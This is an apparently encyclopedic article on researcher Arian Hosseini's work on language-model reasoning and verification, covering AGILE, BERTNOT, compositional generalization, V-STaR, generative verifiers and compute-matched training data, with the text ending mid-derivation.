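# Arian Hosseini: research on language-model reasoning and verification, from Mila to Google DeepMind

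## Career, and early language research at Mila (2018 to 2023)

Arian Hosseini is a machine-learning researcher who works on how language models reason and how to tell whether their answers are right. Hosseini did doctoral research at Mila, an artificial-intelligence institute in Montreal, and the Université de Montréal, and by August 2025 was publishing from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hosseini's best-known result, presented with Yuan and colleagues in *V-STaR* (2024), is a method that uses the wrong answers earlier methods threw away to train a language model to judge solutions. Hosseini's papers from 2018 to 2023 are mostly about how well neural networks understand language.

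### Career

A bibliography page, dblp's *Seyed Arian Hosseini*, collects the publications under the longer form of the name, and a few early papers have the spelling Seyedarian Hosseini. The steps that have a date are these:

- In 2018 the first papers came out. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, place Hosseini at Mila and the Université de Montréal. Most of the co-authors worked at DeepMind, and the title page mentions an internship there, but the intern was Dzmitry Bahdanau.
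- In April 2023 Hosseini won a $20,000 scholarship that goes each year to one student in the university's computer science department. According to Druide informatique's *Arian Hosseini Is Awarded the Seventh Antidote Scholarship in Natural Language Processing* (2023), a press release from the software company that endowed the prize, Hosseini was then a PhD student at Mila under Aaron Courville.
- By August 2024 Hosseini had been an intern at Google. The acknowledgements of *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) date the work to "HB and AH's internship at Google", initials that fit its first two authors, Hritik Bansal and Arian Hosseini.
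- In October 2024 Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, still gave Mila as Hosseini's only affiliation.
- In August 2025 Badola, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Puzzles*, listed Hosseini under Google DeepMind alone, without a job title. This is the best evidence for the current role.

Rishabh Agarwal, a DeepMind researcher, co-wrote five of the six papers that dblp records for Hosseini in 2024. Agarwal lists Hosseini among past mentees and student researchers and gives V-STaR as the project.

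It is unclear whether or when Hosseini completed the doctorate. The move to Google DeepMind is consistent with a finished degree but does not establish one. Hosseini's earlier degrees are also unknown. There is no good evidence that Hosseini ever worked at Microsoft Research. *V-STaR* names that laboratory on its title page, but it gives all the co-authors' institutions in a single list, and at least one co-author, Alessandro Sordoni, did work there.

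Hosseini appears to have made no public statement on AI alignment, safety or governance.

### Terms that the later papers need

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. It generates text by repeatedly drawing a word from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on a large, general collection of writing. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as mathematics problems with worked solutions, to make those solutions more probable.

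Most work on reasoning has the model write out its intermediate steps before the answer, which is called a chain of thought. In one problem from GSM8K, a standard test set of grade-school word problems, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of the Scottish ones are female. To find the number of female Scottish unicorns, the model would first work out that 9 unicorns are Scottish, then that 6 of those are female. MATH is a harder set of competition problems. Hosseini and colleagues noted in 2024 that even cheap commercial models scored above 90% on GSM8K, so by then models had little room to improve on it.

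A generator is a model that writes candidate solutions, and a verifier is a model that scores how likely each candidate is to be correct. To train a verifier, researchers usually sample many solutions from a generator and label each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known answer. Some of these labels are wrong, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning (a false positive).

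The later papers often use two measures, pass@1 and best-of-k. Pass@1 is the chance that a single solution drawn from the generator is correct. Best-of-k is the accuracy when the generator writes k solutions and the one the verifier ranks highest is used as the answer. The two measures are the same when k is 1. If a generator solves a problem 30% of the time, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A perfect verifier would therefore raise accuracy on that problem to about 97%, while choosing at random would leave it at 30%. Self-consistency, a common alternative that needs no verifier, takes the most frequent final answer among the samples.

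### Learning what an instruction means from finished examples

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the task is given as a sentence, the scoring program has to interpret it. For an instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks", somebody must write code that accepts every valid L, in any position or orientation, and ignores any blue blocks. Writing such code for unrestricted natural language would require solving language understanding first.

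Bahdanau and colleagues replaced the scoring program with a neural network called a reward model. Their framework, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains the reward model alongside the policy, the network that moves the agent. The reward model takes an instruction and a picture of the world and estimates the probability D that the picture fulfils the instruction. The policy receives a reward of 1 when D exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

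The reward model learns from positive and negative examples. The positives come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with finished goal states, so nobody has to demonstrate how to reach those states. The negatives come from the policy's recent attempts, each paired with the instruction it was trying to carry out. The loss is −log D for a positive example and −log(1 − D) for a negative one, where D is the reward model's output, so training raises D on positives and lowers it on negatives.

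This becomes a problem once the policy gets good, because many of its attempts are then successes, and training teaches the reward model to reject them. The reward model deteriorates, which makes the policy worse too. The researchers found a crude but effective fix, which was to rank the policy's attempts by D, discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and treat only the rest as failures. The best setting kept 25% of the attempts. When the researchers kept more, learning started faster but performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps.

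The experiments took place in a small grid world where the agent moves around and rearranges coloured blocks. The first task had 990 possible instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. The researchers could also program the true reward for this task, so they used it as a comparison. AGILE reached a success rate of 99.5%. The same learning algorithm with the true reward learned more slowly and needed an extra training objective to reach 99.9%. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that the reward model's early mistakes helped AGILE learn faster. In the first 20 million steps, 20 to 50% of the model's decisions were false positives, depending on the setting, and these may have given the agent some reward to learn from before it could follow the instructions well.

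The researchers ran two further tests of whether the reward model had learned the meaning of the instructions or just memorised cases. In the first, they held 10% of the instructions out of training, and the agent did as well on those as on the rest. In the second, they changed the physics so that red squares could not be moved, and success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98% to 52%. They then trained the policy further, using rewards from the old reward model, which was kept frozen, and success rose to 69.3%. Knowledge of what the goal looks like therefore carried over to the changed world, though the recovery was partial.

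The second task is a better test of the method's purpose, because nobody wrote a reward function for it. The agent had to arrange blocks into shapes. There were 36 instructions and about 390 million correct end states, of which training used 100,000. Human judges accepted 58% of 200 final arrangements. They accepted 92% of those with four blocks on the grid but 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

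The method needed a lot of data, even in such a small world. On the first task, 8,000 examples gave a success rate of 60%, and the best results took more than 100,000. The instructions also came from a small artificial grammar, very different from the way people phrase things themselves. Hosseini was fifth of seven authors, and the work came mainly from Bahdanau's internship. It is relevant to his later research because it already used a learned judge that trained on the failures of the system it judged. Identifying those failures is easier in V-STaR, because mathematics answers can be checked against a key, so there is no need to guess which attempts failed.

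The other papers from these years had different first authors. dblp lists two more from 2018, *Fashion-Gen*, which introduced a fashion dataset, and *Commonsense mining as knowledge base completion?*. *Ordered Memory* (2019), with Yikang Shen as first author and Hosseini third of six, gave a recurrent network a stack-like memory, with an attention mechanism to control what the network writes and erases. The abstract reproduced by Mila reports that the model achieved strong results on logical inference and produced tree structures that matched the true ones.

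### Teaching BERT the word "not"

Hosseini's first paper as lead author in this record, from 2021, concerns BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in blanks. Earlier work by Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze had shown that BERT often completes "The capital of Cuba is ..." and "The capital of Cuba is not ..." with the same word, Havana. Its completions seemed to depend on the subject of the sentence and not on the negation.

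Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, addressed the problem with extra training. To produce a large number of negated sentences, they first wrote rules that negate Wikipedia sentences based on their grammatical analysis. The rules covered all but 31 of 930 randomly chosen sentences, and a native speaker judged 94 of 100 resulting sentences correct.

The training signal is an "unlikelihood" loss. While ordinary training makes the right word more probable, this loss adds a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to a word that should not appear. The penalty is close to zero when p is small and grows without limit as p approaches 1.

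It is easy to tell which words should not appear when the sentence concerns a plain fact, but not when it is something like "He did not advocate navigational improvements on the Sangamon River", because nobody can tell who "he" is or whether the sentence is true. Hosseini and colleagues got around this by putting the original sentence before the negated one. If "Humans have a rational soul" comes first, then "soul" is the wrong way to complete "Humans do not have a rational ...", whether or not the first sentence is true. This let them use any sentence, and when they tried the penalty without the added sentence, the results were poor.

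Training only on penalties might erase what the model had already learned, so half the paired examples repeated the original sentence without negating it. On these, a second loss kept the model's predictions close to those of the unmodified BERT. The researchers called the resulting model BERTNOT.

They tested it on LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, and on its negated version. The error rate on the negated version is the percentage of cases in which the model's first choice is the word that the negation rules out. The table gives this rate for each of the four parts of the test, with their average in the last column. The middle row is a control trained with only the second, conservative loss.

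| Model | SQuAD | ConceptNet | T-REx | Google-RE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.61 | 2.24 | 21.42 | 3.76 | 9.0 |
| Control | 4.97 | 1.19 | 21.77 | 3.99 | 8.0 |
| BERTNOT | 2.10 | 0.73 | 11.86 | 1.10 | 3.9 |

The 4% error rate is an average of very uneven results. On T-REx, a collection of facts from Wikidata, BERTNOT still got nearly 12% wrong. On SQuAD and ConceptNet, a good part of the gain also appeared in the control, which had no unlikelihood training. On the other two datasets, the control did no better than plain BERT. Accuracy on ordinary, non-negated facts hardly changed, which was the purpose of the second loss.

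A low error rate here is weaker evidence of understanding than it may seem, because the model only has to avoid one word. BERTNOT ranked Microsoft first when asked who does not develop iOS, which is a sensible answer. But when asked where the French writer Charles Nodier did not die, it answered "vain", as in "did not die in vain", which is grammatical but does not name a place.

Hosseini and colleagues also tried a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On a small dataset, RTE, accuracy on examples with negation rose from 65.5% to 74.5%. On two much larger datasets, the gain was under two points (44.2% to 46.0% on SNLI, 60.6% to 60.9% on MNLI). They guessed that long fine-tuning on the large datasets erased what the model had learned about negation. Mixing some of the unlikelihood training back in did not help, so the cause remained unclear.

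### Recombining known parts

A person who understands "green plate", "black plate" and "green vase" will understand "black vase" without having heard it before. Researchers call this compositional generalization, and neural networks had long been bad at it. By 2022, the largest language models could learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, with no change to the model itself (in-context learning). They also improved with size, which raised the question of whether the weakness would disappear as models grew.

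Hosseini, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning*, measured how the gap changes with scale. Every task was a translation from ordinary language into a formal one:

- SCAN turns commands into action sequences, so that "walk thrice" becomes three walk actions.
- CFQ turns questions such as "Who directed Elysium" into database queries.
- GeoQuery turns questions into SQL, another database language.

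Each dataset has two halves that share their basic vocabulary but combine it differently. The researchers drew the examples in the prompt either from the same half as the test question or from the other half, and they tested on questions from both halves. ID (in distribution) is the average accuracy in the first case, and OOD (out of distribution) is the average accuracy in the second. The relative gap, (ID − OOD) / ID, is the share of its accuracy that a model loses when the combinations are new. The researchers also chose examples that together contained, as far as possible, every word and symbol the answer would need. Ten examples covered all or nearly all of them, so failures with ten examples were seldom due to missing vocabulary.

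The study tested four model families: OPT, BLOOM, CodeGen and Codex. In all four, larger models had a smaller relative gap on GeoQuery. Codex and CodeGen, the two families with the most training on program code, had higher accuracy on new combinations and smaller gaps. Hosseini and colleagues thought this was natural because SQL resembles a programming language.

The study covered four model families and three datasets, but its evidence for a general trend is limited. Every family except Codex scored below 1% on SCAN and CFQ, too low to compute a meaningful gap, so only GeoQuery allows a comparison across families. For Codex, adding examples to the prompt narrowed the gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but widened it on SCAN. Codex came in only two sizes, both larger than any other model in the study, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of training on code. The paper calls for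 comparing models that differ only in their training data.

Models with very different accuracy can have the same relative gap. The gap is one fifth for a model that falls from 50% to 40%, and also for one that falls from 5% to 4%. On SCAN, the larger Codex model scored 16% on new combinations and the smaller one 2%, but their relative gaps were about the same. The researchers therefore plotted the gap against accuracy rather than relying on either alone.

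These scores come from 2022 models and are a poor guide to current ones. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues studied the same question in much stronger models, using pairs of linked school problems.

Before V-STaR, Hosseini was also the seventh of nine authors on *Deep Language Networks* (2023), whose first author was Alessandro Sordoni. The method feeds the output of one language-model call, or layer, into a second and learns the prompts for both, much as ordinary training learns the weights of a network's layers. According to the abstract in Mila's listing, two of these language-model layers could do better than one.

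## V-STaR: learning to check solutions from wrong answers (2024)

V-STaR (Verification for Self-Taught Reasoners) is a method for training two language models, a generator trained on its own correct solutions and a verifier trained on both the correct and incorrect ones. Hosseini and colleagues posted the paper on 9 February 2024, while Hosseini was a doctoral student at Mila, revised it that August, and presented it at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Philadelphia that October. Hosseini was the first author and, with Rishabh Agarwal, one of two corresponding authors.

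### What earlier methods discarded

Worked solutions are slow and expensive for people to write, so researchers looked for ways to have a model produce its own training examples. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the method that V-STaR is named after. They showed a model a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning for thousands of problems with known answers. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the improved model to write the next batch.

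In this loop, the model learns nothing from problems it cannot solve, so it eventually stops improving. Zelikman and colleagues partly fixed this by giving the model the right answer as a hint, then adding the resulting reasoning to the training data with the hint removed. This makes some use of the failed problems, but the method still discards the incorrect solutions.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses a single round with many more samples. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions for each GSM8K training problem. They dropped any with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. This raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, from 35.9% to 41.7%. It did not help the 33-billion-parameter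 version, which produced an average of 88.7 correct solutions per problem, only 2.78 of them distinct. ReST-EM, which Avi Singh and colleagues published in 2023, repeats the sampling and filtering over several rounds.

All three methods fine-tune only on correct solutions. Hosseini and colleagues pointed out that the discarded incorrect solutions are often a large share of the output, especially on hard problems, and that a model could learn about common errors by comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Verifiers were already trained on both kinds, but the standard method, from Karl Cobbe and colleagues in 2021, took all its examples from one fixed generator. V-STaR takes them from a series of improving generators, whose mistakes should be harder to spot.

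### The algorithm

The starting material is a set of problems with human-written solutions. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the human-written solutions to get the first generator. Keep a copy, which will later be the verifier's starting point.
2. Sample 16 solutions to every training problem from the current generator.
3. Label each solution. A mathematics solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known one, and a program if it passes all its test cases.
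4. Add the correct solutions to the generator's training data, and all the solutions, with their labels, to the verifier's. Both collections also include the human-written solutions as correct examples.
5. Fine-tune the pretrained model again, from scratch, on the generator's enlarged data. Return to step 2 until there have been three rounds of sampling.
6. Pair correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem, and train the verifier on the pairs.

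The programming runs started slightly differently. Their first samples came from a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned but had three worked examples in its prompt.

In one GSM8K problem, Andy walks 50 metres to school, comes home, and then goes to the market, covering 140 metres in total. The problem asks how far the market is from the house. One sampled solution subtracts both school trips and correctly gets 40 metres, while another subtracts only one and gets 90. STaR would keep the first solution and discard the second, whereas V-STaR trains the verifier on the contrast between the pair.

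A problem with ten correct and six incorrect solutions gives up to 60 pairs. A problem that the generator always solves gives none, but one that it never solves still gives some, because the human-written solution can be used as the correct one in each pair.

On new problems, the verifier picks the answer from the final generator's candidates.

### How the verifier learns

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, normally trains a model to write responses that people prefer. Hosseini and colleagues used it to make a judge instead. Their verifier is itself a language model, and its score for a solution is the probability that it would write that solution. Two formulas define the loss L(V) that training minimises:

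r(x, y) = β · [ log V(y|x) − log G(y|x) ]

L(V) = E[ log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) ], where d = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

- x is a problem, y⁺ a correct solution to it and y⁻ an incorrect one.
- V(y|x) is the probability that the verifier gives to the whole solution y.
- G(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, the copy from step 1, which does not change.
- r(x, y) measures how far training has raised or lowered the solution's probability relative to the reference model.
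- β is a positive constant that controls how closely the verifier stays to the reference model.
- d is the value of r for the correct solution minus its value for the incorrect one, so the loss shrinks as d grows.
- E is the average over all the pairs.

The verifier begins as a copy of the reference model, so both values of r start at zero and the loss starts at log 2, about 0.69. If training makes the correct solution's r exceed the incorrect one's by 2, the loss for that pair falls to about 0.13. After training, the researchers ranked candidates by V(y|x), without dividing by the reference probability.

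### Measuring best-of-k

Researchers had usually estimated best-of-k by drawing k solutions at random, checking whether the verifier's favourite was correct, and averaging over several repetitions. This is slow, and the result varies from run to run. Hosseini and colleagues gave a formula that covers every possible draw at once. Take N candidates with no tied scores, sort them from the highest score to the lowest, and number them from 0. Let αᵢ be 1 if candidate i is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

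Best-of-k = [ Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) · αᵢ ] / C(N, k), summing over i from 0 to N − k,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The term C(N − i − 1, k − 1) counts the draws in which candidate i has the top score, since the other k − 1 must all come from the candidates below it.

Suppose the verifier ranks four solutions in the order correct, wrong, correct, wrong, and k is 2. Of the six possible pairs, the first solution is the top choice in three, the second in two and the third in one. Best-of-2 is therefore (3 + 0 + 1)/6 = 2/3, while pass@1 is 1/2. A perfect verifier would rank both correct solutions first and reach 5/6. It could not reach 1 because one of the six pairs contains only wrong solutions.

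### Results

The experiments used Meta's LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To save computing power, Hosseini and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. They trained on GSM8K for mathematics and MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, for programming. They then tested the same models, without further training, on HumanEval for code and a subset of MATH. Each self-training or verification method used 48 samples per training problem, generated either all at once or in three rounds of 16.

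V-STaR's accuracy was 6 to 17 percentage points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher in code than that of earlier methods, which were an iterated form of STaR and a verifier trained on a fixed generator's output. The comparison with STaR favors V-STaR, since V-STaR's figure is best-of-64 and STaR's is pass@1, so some of the gain comes from having 64 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter V-STaR had the same advantage when it beat the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on GSM8K. Comparing V-STaR with its one-round version is a better test of the iterative design, because both had the same sampling budget and used a verifier, and three rounds still did better than one. A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3%.

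The MATH result is weak evidence of transfer to harder mathematics. The subset has only 150 problems, all from the dataset's easiest level and all with plain numbers as answers. With so few problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

Accuracy levelled off from about k = 16. V-STaR was far better than self-consistency up to 64 candidates, after which its lead shrank slightly, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that happen to get high scores. In one problem, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day, the flock has already had 40 cups, and the task is to find how much it needs at the last meal. The most common answer was 2, from dividing the 40 cups among the chickens, but the verifier picked a solution that subtracted 40 from the daily total of 60 to get 20. Self-consistency also has no obvious equivalent for programs, since two correct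 programs can look quite different.

The DPO verifier also beat a discriminative verifier, or ORM, trained on the same data. The ORM was not effective with more than four candidates on GSM8K, and it fell behind the DPO verifier with more than 16 candidates on MBPP. Later work casts doubt on how general this advantage is. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO-style scores with those of an explicit reward model, which has a separate output for the score. Across five settings where the test data differed from the training data, the DPO-style scores were less accurate by 3% on average and 7% at most.

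Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the weakness to reliance on the exact words of a response. Raising the probability of one solution does not necessarily raise that of a paraphrase, so DPO-style scores became less accurate when the researchers reworded or translated the responses. The scores held up as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

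These results do not directly contradict V-STaR's. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model with the same pairwise loss, whereas V-STaR's ORM was trained to classify solutions one at a time. The advantage of V-STaR's DPO verifier may therefore come from training on pairs, not from using the model's own probabilities as scores. Generative verifiers, which output their judgment as text, later outperformed DPO verifiers.

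The scores are now dated. Yuan and colleagues had measured the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 at 41.6% on GSM8K after ordinary fine-tuning. By 2026, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family scored about 80.5% before any self-training.

### Two experiments that did not work

A DPO verifier is a language model, so it could write solutions as well as judge them. When Hosseini and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the verifier's ability to solve problems began to decline after a small number of training updates, while its ability to rank solutions improved sharply within 2,000. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the correct and wrong solutions. Training can reduce the loss while making both less likely, as long as the wrong solution's probability falls further.

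Razin and colleagues later proved that a model can learn to verify in this way without learning to generate. In their example, a 1-billion-parameter model learned to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. It distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks but could not produce any valid cycles.

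In the second experiment, Hosseini and colleagues put the verifier inside the training loop. In each round on MBPP, they sampled 64 programs per problem and kept only the eight correct ones that the verifier ranked highest. After three rounds, pass@1 was 46.3% and best-of-64 was 53.2%, no substantial improvement over the simpler method. They tried only this task and this filtering method, and left open whether putting the verifier in the loop can help.

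A different design did work two years later, in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026). The verifier writes comments on a solution, and the generator then revises the solution. A model finds errors more easily when it can see a correct solution, so Wu and Raghunathan trained the verifier to match, without seeing one, the comments it would have made if it had. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final version.

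The generator was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had stopped improving with ordinary reinforcement learning. On hard mathematics problems, its first-attempt accuracy, before any comments, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, while further ordinary training brought no gain. Only part of the improvement came from the trained verifier. Across all the test problems, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 29.8% when the generator commented on its own work, and to 31.2% with the trained verifier.

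The contrast with V-STaR makes sense because V-STaR's verifier chose among programs that had already passed their tests, so it could add little information. Comments on a failed attempt can help the generator fix it, and revision can produce a correct solution even when every initial sample is wrong, which ranking cannot do.

### What the labels leave out

V-STaR needs a known answer or a set of test cases for every training problem, though not for the problems it later solves. It therefore can't be trained on open questions or on tasks without an automatic check, such as essay writing.

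For mathematics, the labels also ignore the reasoning, so a solution with flawed reasoning but a correct answer enters the generator's data and is treated as the preferred solution in a verifier's training pair. *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) addresses this problem for verifiers by having a language model repeatedly compare its own solutions in pairs to select those with sound reasoning. Verifiers trained on the selected solutions did better on three reasoning benchmarks than verifiers trained in the usual way.

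Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, focused on the generator. Zhang's filter recalculates the arithmetic in each solution and rejects solutions with contradictory intermediate values or impossible quantities, such as a negative number of people. In the first round on GSM8K, it rejected about 34% of the solutions that had the right answer. Over five rounds, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 91.0%, compared with 85.8% when Zhang checked only the answers. Zhang also used DPO to train a model to prefer sound solutions to those that reached the right answer by luck, which V-STaR's labels cannot distinguish, but this raised the final score only to 91.2%.

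It is unclear how much V-STaR would gain from such a filter. Zhang tested one model and kept training it from round to round, which lets errors build up, whereas V-STaR returns to the pretrained model each time. The checks are also crude, since a solution can pass the arithmetic check with 20% of its calculations wrong. The bibliography of Zhang's paper also wrongly lists Hosseini as a co-author of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

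Another weakness is that easy problems yield many correct solutions and hard ones few, so the generator trains most on what it can already do. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaSTaR* that over ten rounds of STaR on a science test, some problems appeared in training 10 to 13 times and harder ones only once or twice. Their method favours problems it has not sampled recently and, among them, those the model solves least often. It mixes in easier problems while the model is still weak. The method had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks they tried and used 58.6% less computation on average than the most accurate alternative.

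Koh and colleagues include the easier problems partly to limit false positives, which are correct answers reached through flawed reasoning. When they favoured hard problems without including easier ones, false positives became 9% more common on average. They treat V-STaR's verifier as a complement that improves results when the model is in use but requires extra computation. They also note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, two Chinese reasoning models from 2025, used the older STaR step alongside reinforcement learning.

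## Research at Google DeepMind: written verification, cheaper training data and linked problems (2024)

A V-STaR verifier scores each solution without giving reasons. Six months later, *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) described a verifier that writes out its check of a solution before giving a verdict. Lunjun Zhang led the project and ran almost all the experiments. The title page marks as a core contributor Hosseini, who was responsible for the discriminative and DPO verifiers used as baselines, including the kind used in V-STaR.

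This paper and the next, on training data that takes less compute to generate, came out of the Google internship. In October 2024, Hosseini led a third paper from Mila, on linked mathematics problems, with co-authors at Google DeepMind.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

A discriminative verifier takes a problem and a solution and outputs one number, z. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns z into a score r between 0 and 1. Training raises r for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones, using the same loss as AGILE's reward model. The verifier is a language model, but this set-up doesn't use its ability to generate text.

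Zhang and colleagues instead appended a question to each solution, "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and trained the model to continue with the right word. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the score is the probability of the token "Yes":

r(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, I)

Here x is the problem, y is the solution and I is the added question. This basic generative verifier, or GenRM, did about as well as the discriminative verifier or slightly better, so changing the format alone helped little.

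The larger gain came from GenRM-CoT, which first writes a chain of thought about the solution, usually going through it step by step, and only then answers the question. Since the model samples this text, two checks of the same solution can reach different verdicts. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled K = 32 checks, v₁ to v₃₂, and averaged the results:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σ p(Yes | x, y, vᵢ, I)

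They called this majority voting, but it averages probabilities, so a hesitant "Yes" counts for less than a confident one.

In one GSM8K problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with streaming services. Netflix costs $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying them together. One sampled solution took $10 as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, so it priced the bundle at $8 and gave Tim's saving as $42. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.999, high enough to beat almost any correct solution under best-of-k. GenRM-CoT wrote that the bundle costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it, making the total $26 and the saving $34. Its averaged score for the solution was 0.0015.

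#### Where the training checks came from

GenRM-CoT is trained on written checks. For simple string tasks, a program could produce them. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a commercial Google model, write them. Keeping every check whose verdict matches the known label leaves many poor ones, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guess is right half the time.

To fix this, they showed Gemini a reference solution, meaning another generated solution that had reached the right answer, and asked it to use this to find the faulty step. They then filtered the checks by verdict as before. Using a reference markedly improved the trained verifier, as did including several checks of each solution. The verifier's own training input doesn't include the reference, so the verifier can work without one, but it still learns the format. In the cable example, it labels the line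 giving the bundle's price as $16 "Expected Answer", although it had no answer to consult. Part of its checking is solving the problem again.

GenRM-CoT can reach the right verdict even when its written check is faulty. In another example, a shop sells scoops of ice cream at $1.50 each and gives one free for every two bought, and Erin has $6. GenRM-CoT correctly rejected the answer of 3 scoops, but its check worked out a total of 6 and then stated that the answer was 4. Such a check is the verifier's equivalent of a false positive solution, and filtering the training data by verdict cannot remove it.

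The same model can learn to solve and to check, because both tasks now consist of predicting text. The combined loss is

L = L(checks) + λ · L(correct solutions)

where each term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the negative log-probability of the target text. The constant λ was 1/4 for GSM8K and 1/3 for the string tasks. Adding solutions improved checking on every task, although too many made it worse. Adding checks also improved solving, more on the string tasks than on GSM8K. V-STaR's DPO verifier, by contrast, had lost its ability to solve problems as it learned to rank them.

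#### Results and later evidence

The verifiers were versions of Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. The string tasks were sorting words and joining their last letters. Training used lists of two to four words, and the tests used longer ones.

| Test | Generator | Verifier | k | Pass@1 | Best-of-k with GenRM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String tasks (average) | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B | 32 | 5% | 45.3% |
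| GSM8K | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemma2 9B | 16 | 73% | 93.4% |
| MATH (500 problems) | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemma2 9B, trained on GSM8K | 32 | 28% | 44.6% |

As with V-STaR, these gains come partly from having many attempts, so it is more informative to compare GenRM-CoT with other ways of choosing among the same attempts. GenRM-CoT beat the discriminative and DPO verifiers, self-consistency, and Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to act as a judge without special training. Its lead over the discriminative verifier could be small. On four mathematics subjects from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the lead ranged from 0.5 points in elementary mathematics to 3.5 in abstract algebra.

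On MATH, GenRM-CoT matched the discriminative verifier's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions, 5 instead of 32. Counting only solutions understates the computation required, because GenRM-CoT checks each solution 32 times, for a total of 160 written checks.

Newer models also check better when they reason for longer. On *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of finding errors in difficult open-ended mathematics, more reasoning raised the step-level score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6, and GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) says generative verifiers often fall short where checking is inherently hard, and presents verifiers with longer reasoning, such as ThinkPRM, as the response. These results support the basic idea, but 2024-style checks were too short for harder material.

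The compute needed for written verification is a more serious problem. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of verifier on solutions that a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model generated for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Scoring 32 solutions with a discriminative verifier added 2% to the compute used to generate them, while writing one check of each solution added about 155%.

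Used alone, the verifier that needed less compute chose the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for self-consistency. But when Montgomery and colleagues added up its scores for each final answer and took the answer with the highest total, accuracy rose to 68.8%. With equal compute, such combinations beat written verification by up to 15.3%. Written verification did better only when the total budget exceeded roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions, by which point extra solutions improved accuracy little.

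The generative verifier takes more compute partly because it is larger, with 32 billion parameters to the discriminative verifier's 1.5 billion. A smaller generative verifier would make the comparison fairer and perhaps more realistic, since *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that practitioners often choose verifiers that are smaller than the generator and take less compute. Even so, GenRM-CoT's advantage at a fixed number of solutions does not carry over to a small fixed compute budget.

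### More training data from a weaker model

Hosseini had already studied fixed computing budgets in his other paper from August 2024, *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*. At the time, developers often trained models on solutions from the strongest model available. Hritik Bansal, Hosseini and three co-authors asked whether the same computing power would be better used on a smaller, weaker model that can produce more solutions.

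A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it generates. Sampling S solutions to each of n problems, with W tokens per solution, therefore costs n × S × W × 2P. Setting this cost equal for the two models cancels n, W and the 2, which leaves

S(weak) = [P(strong) / P(weak)] × S(strong)

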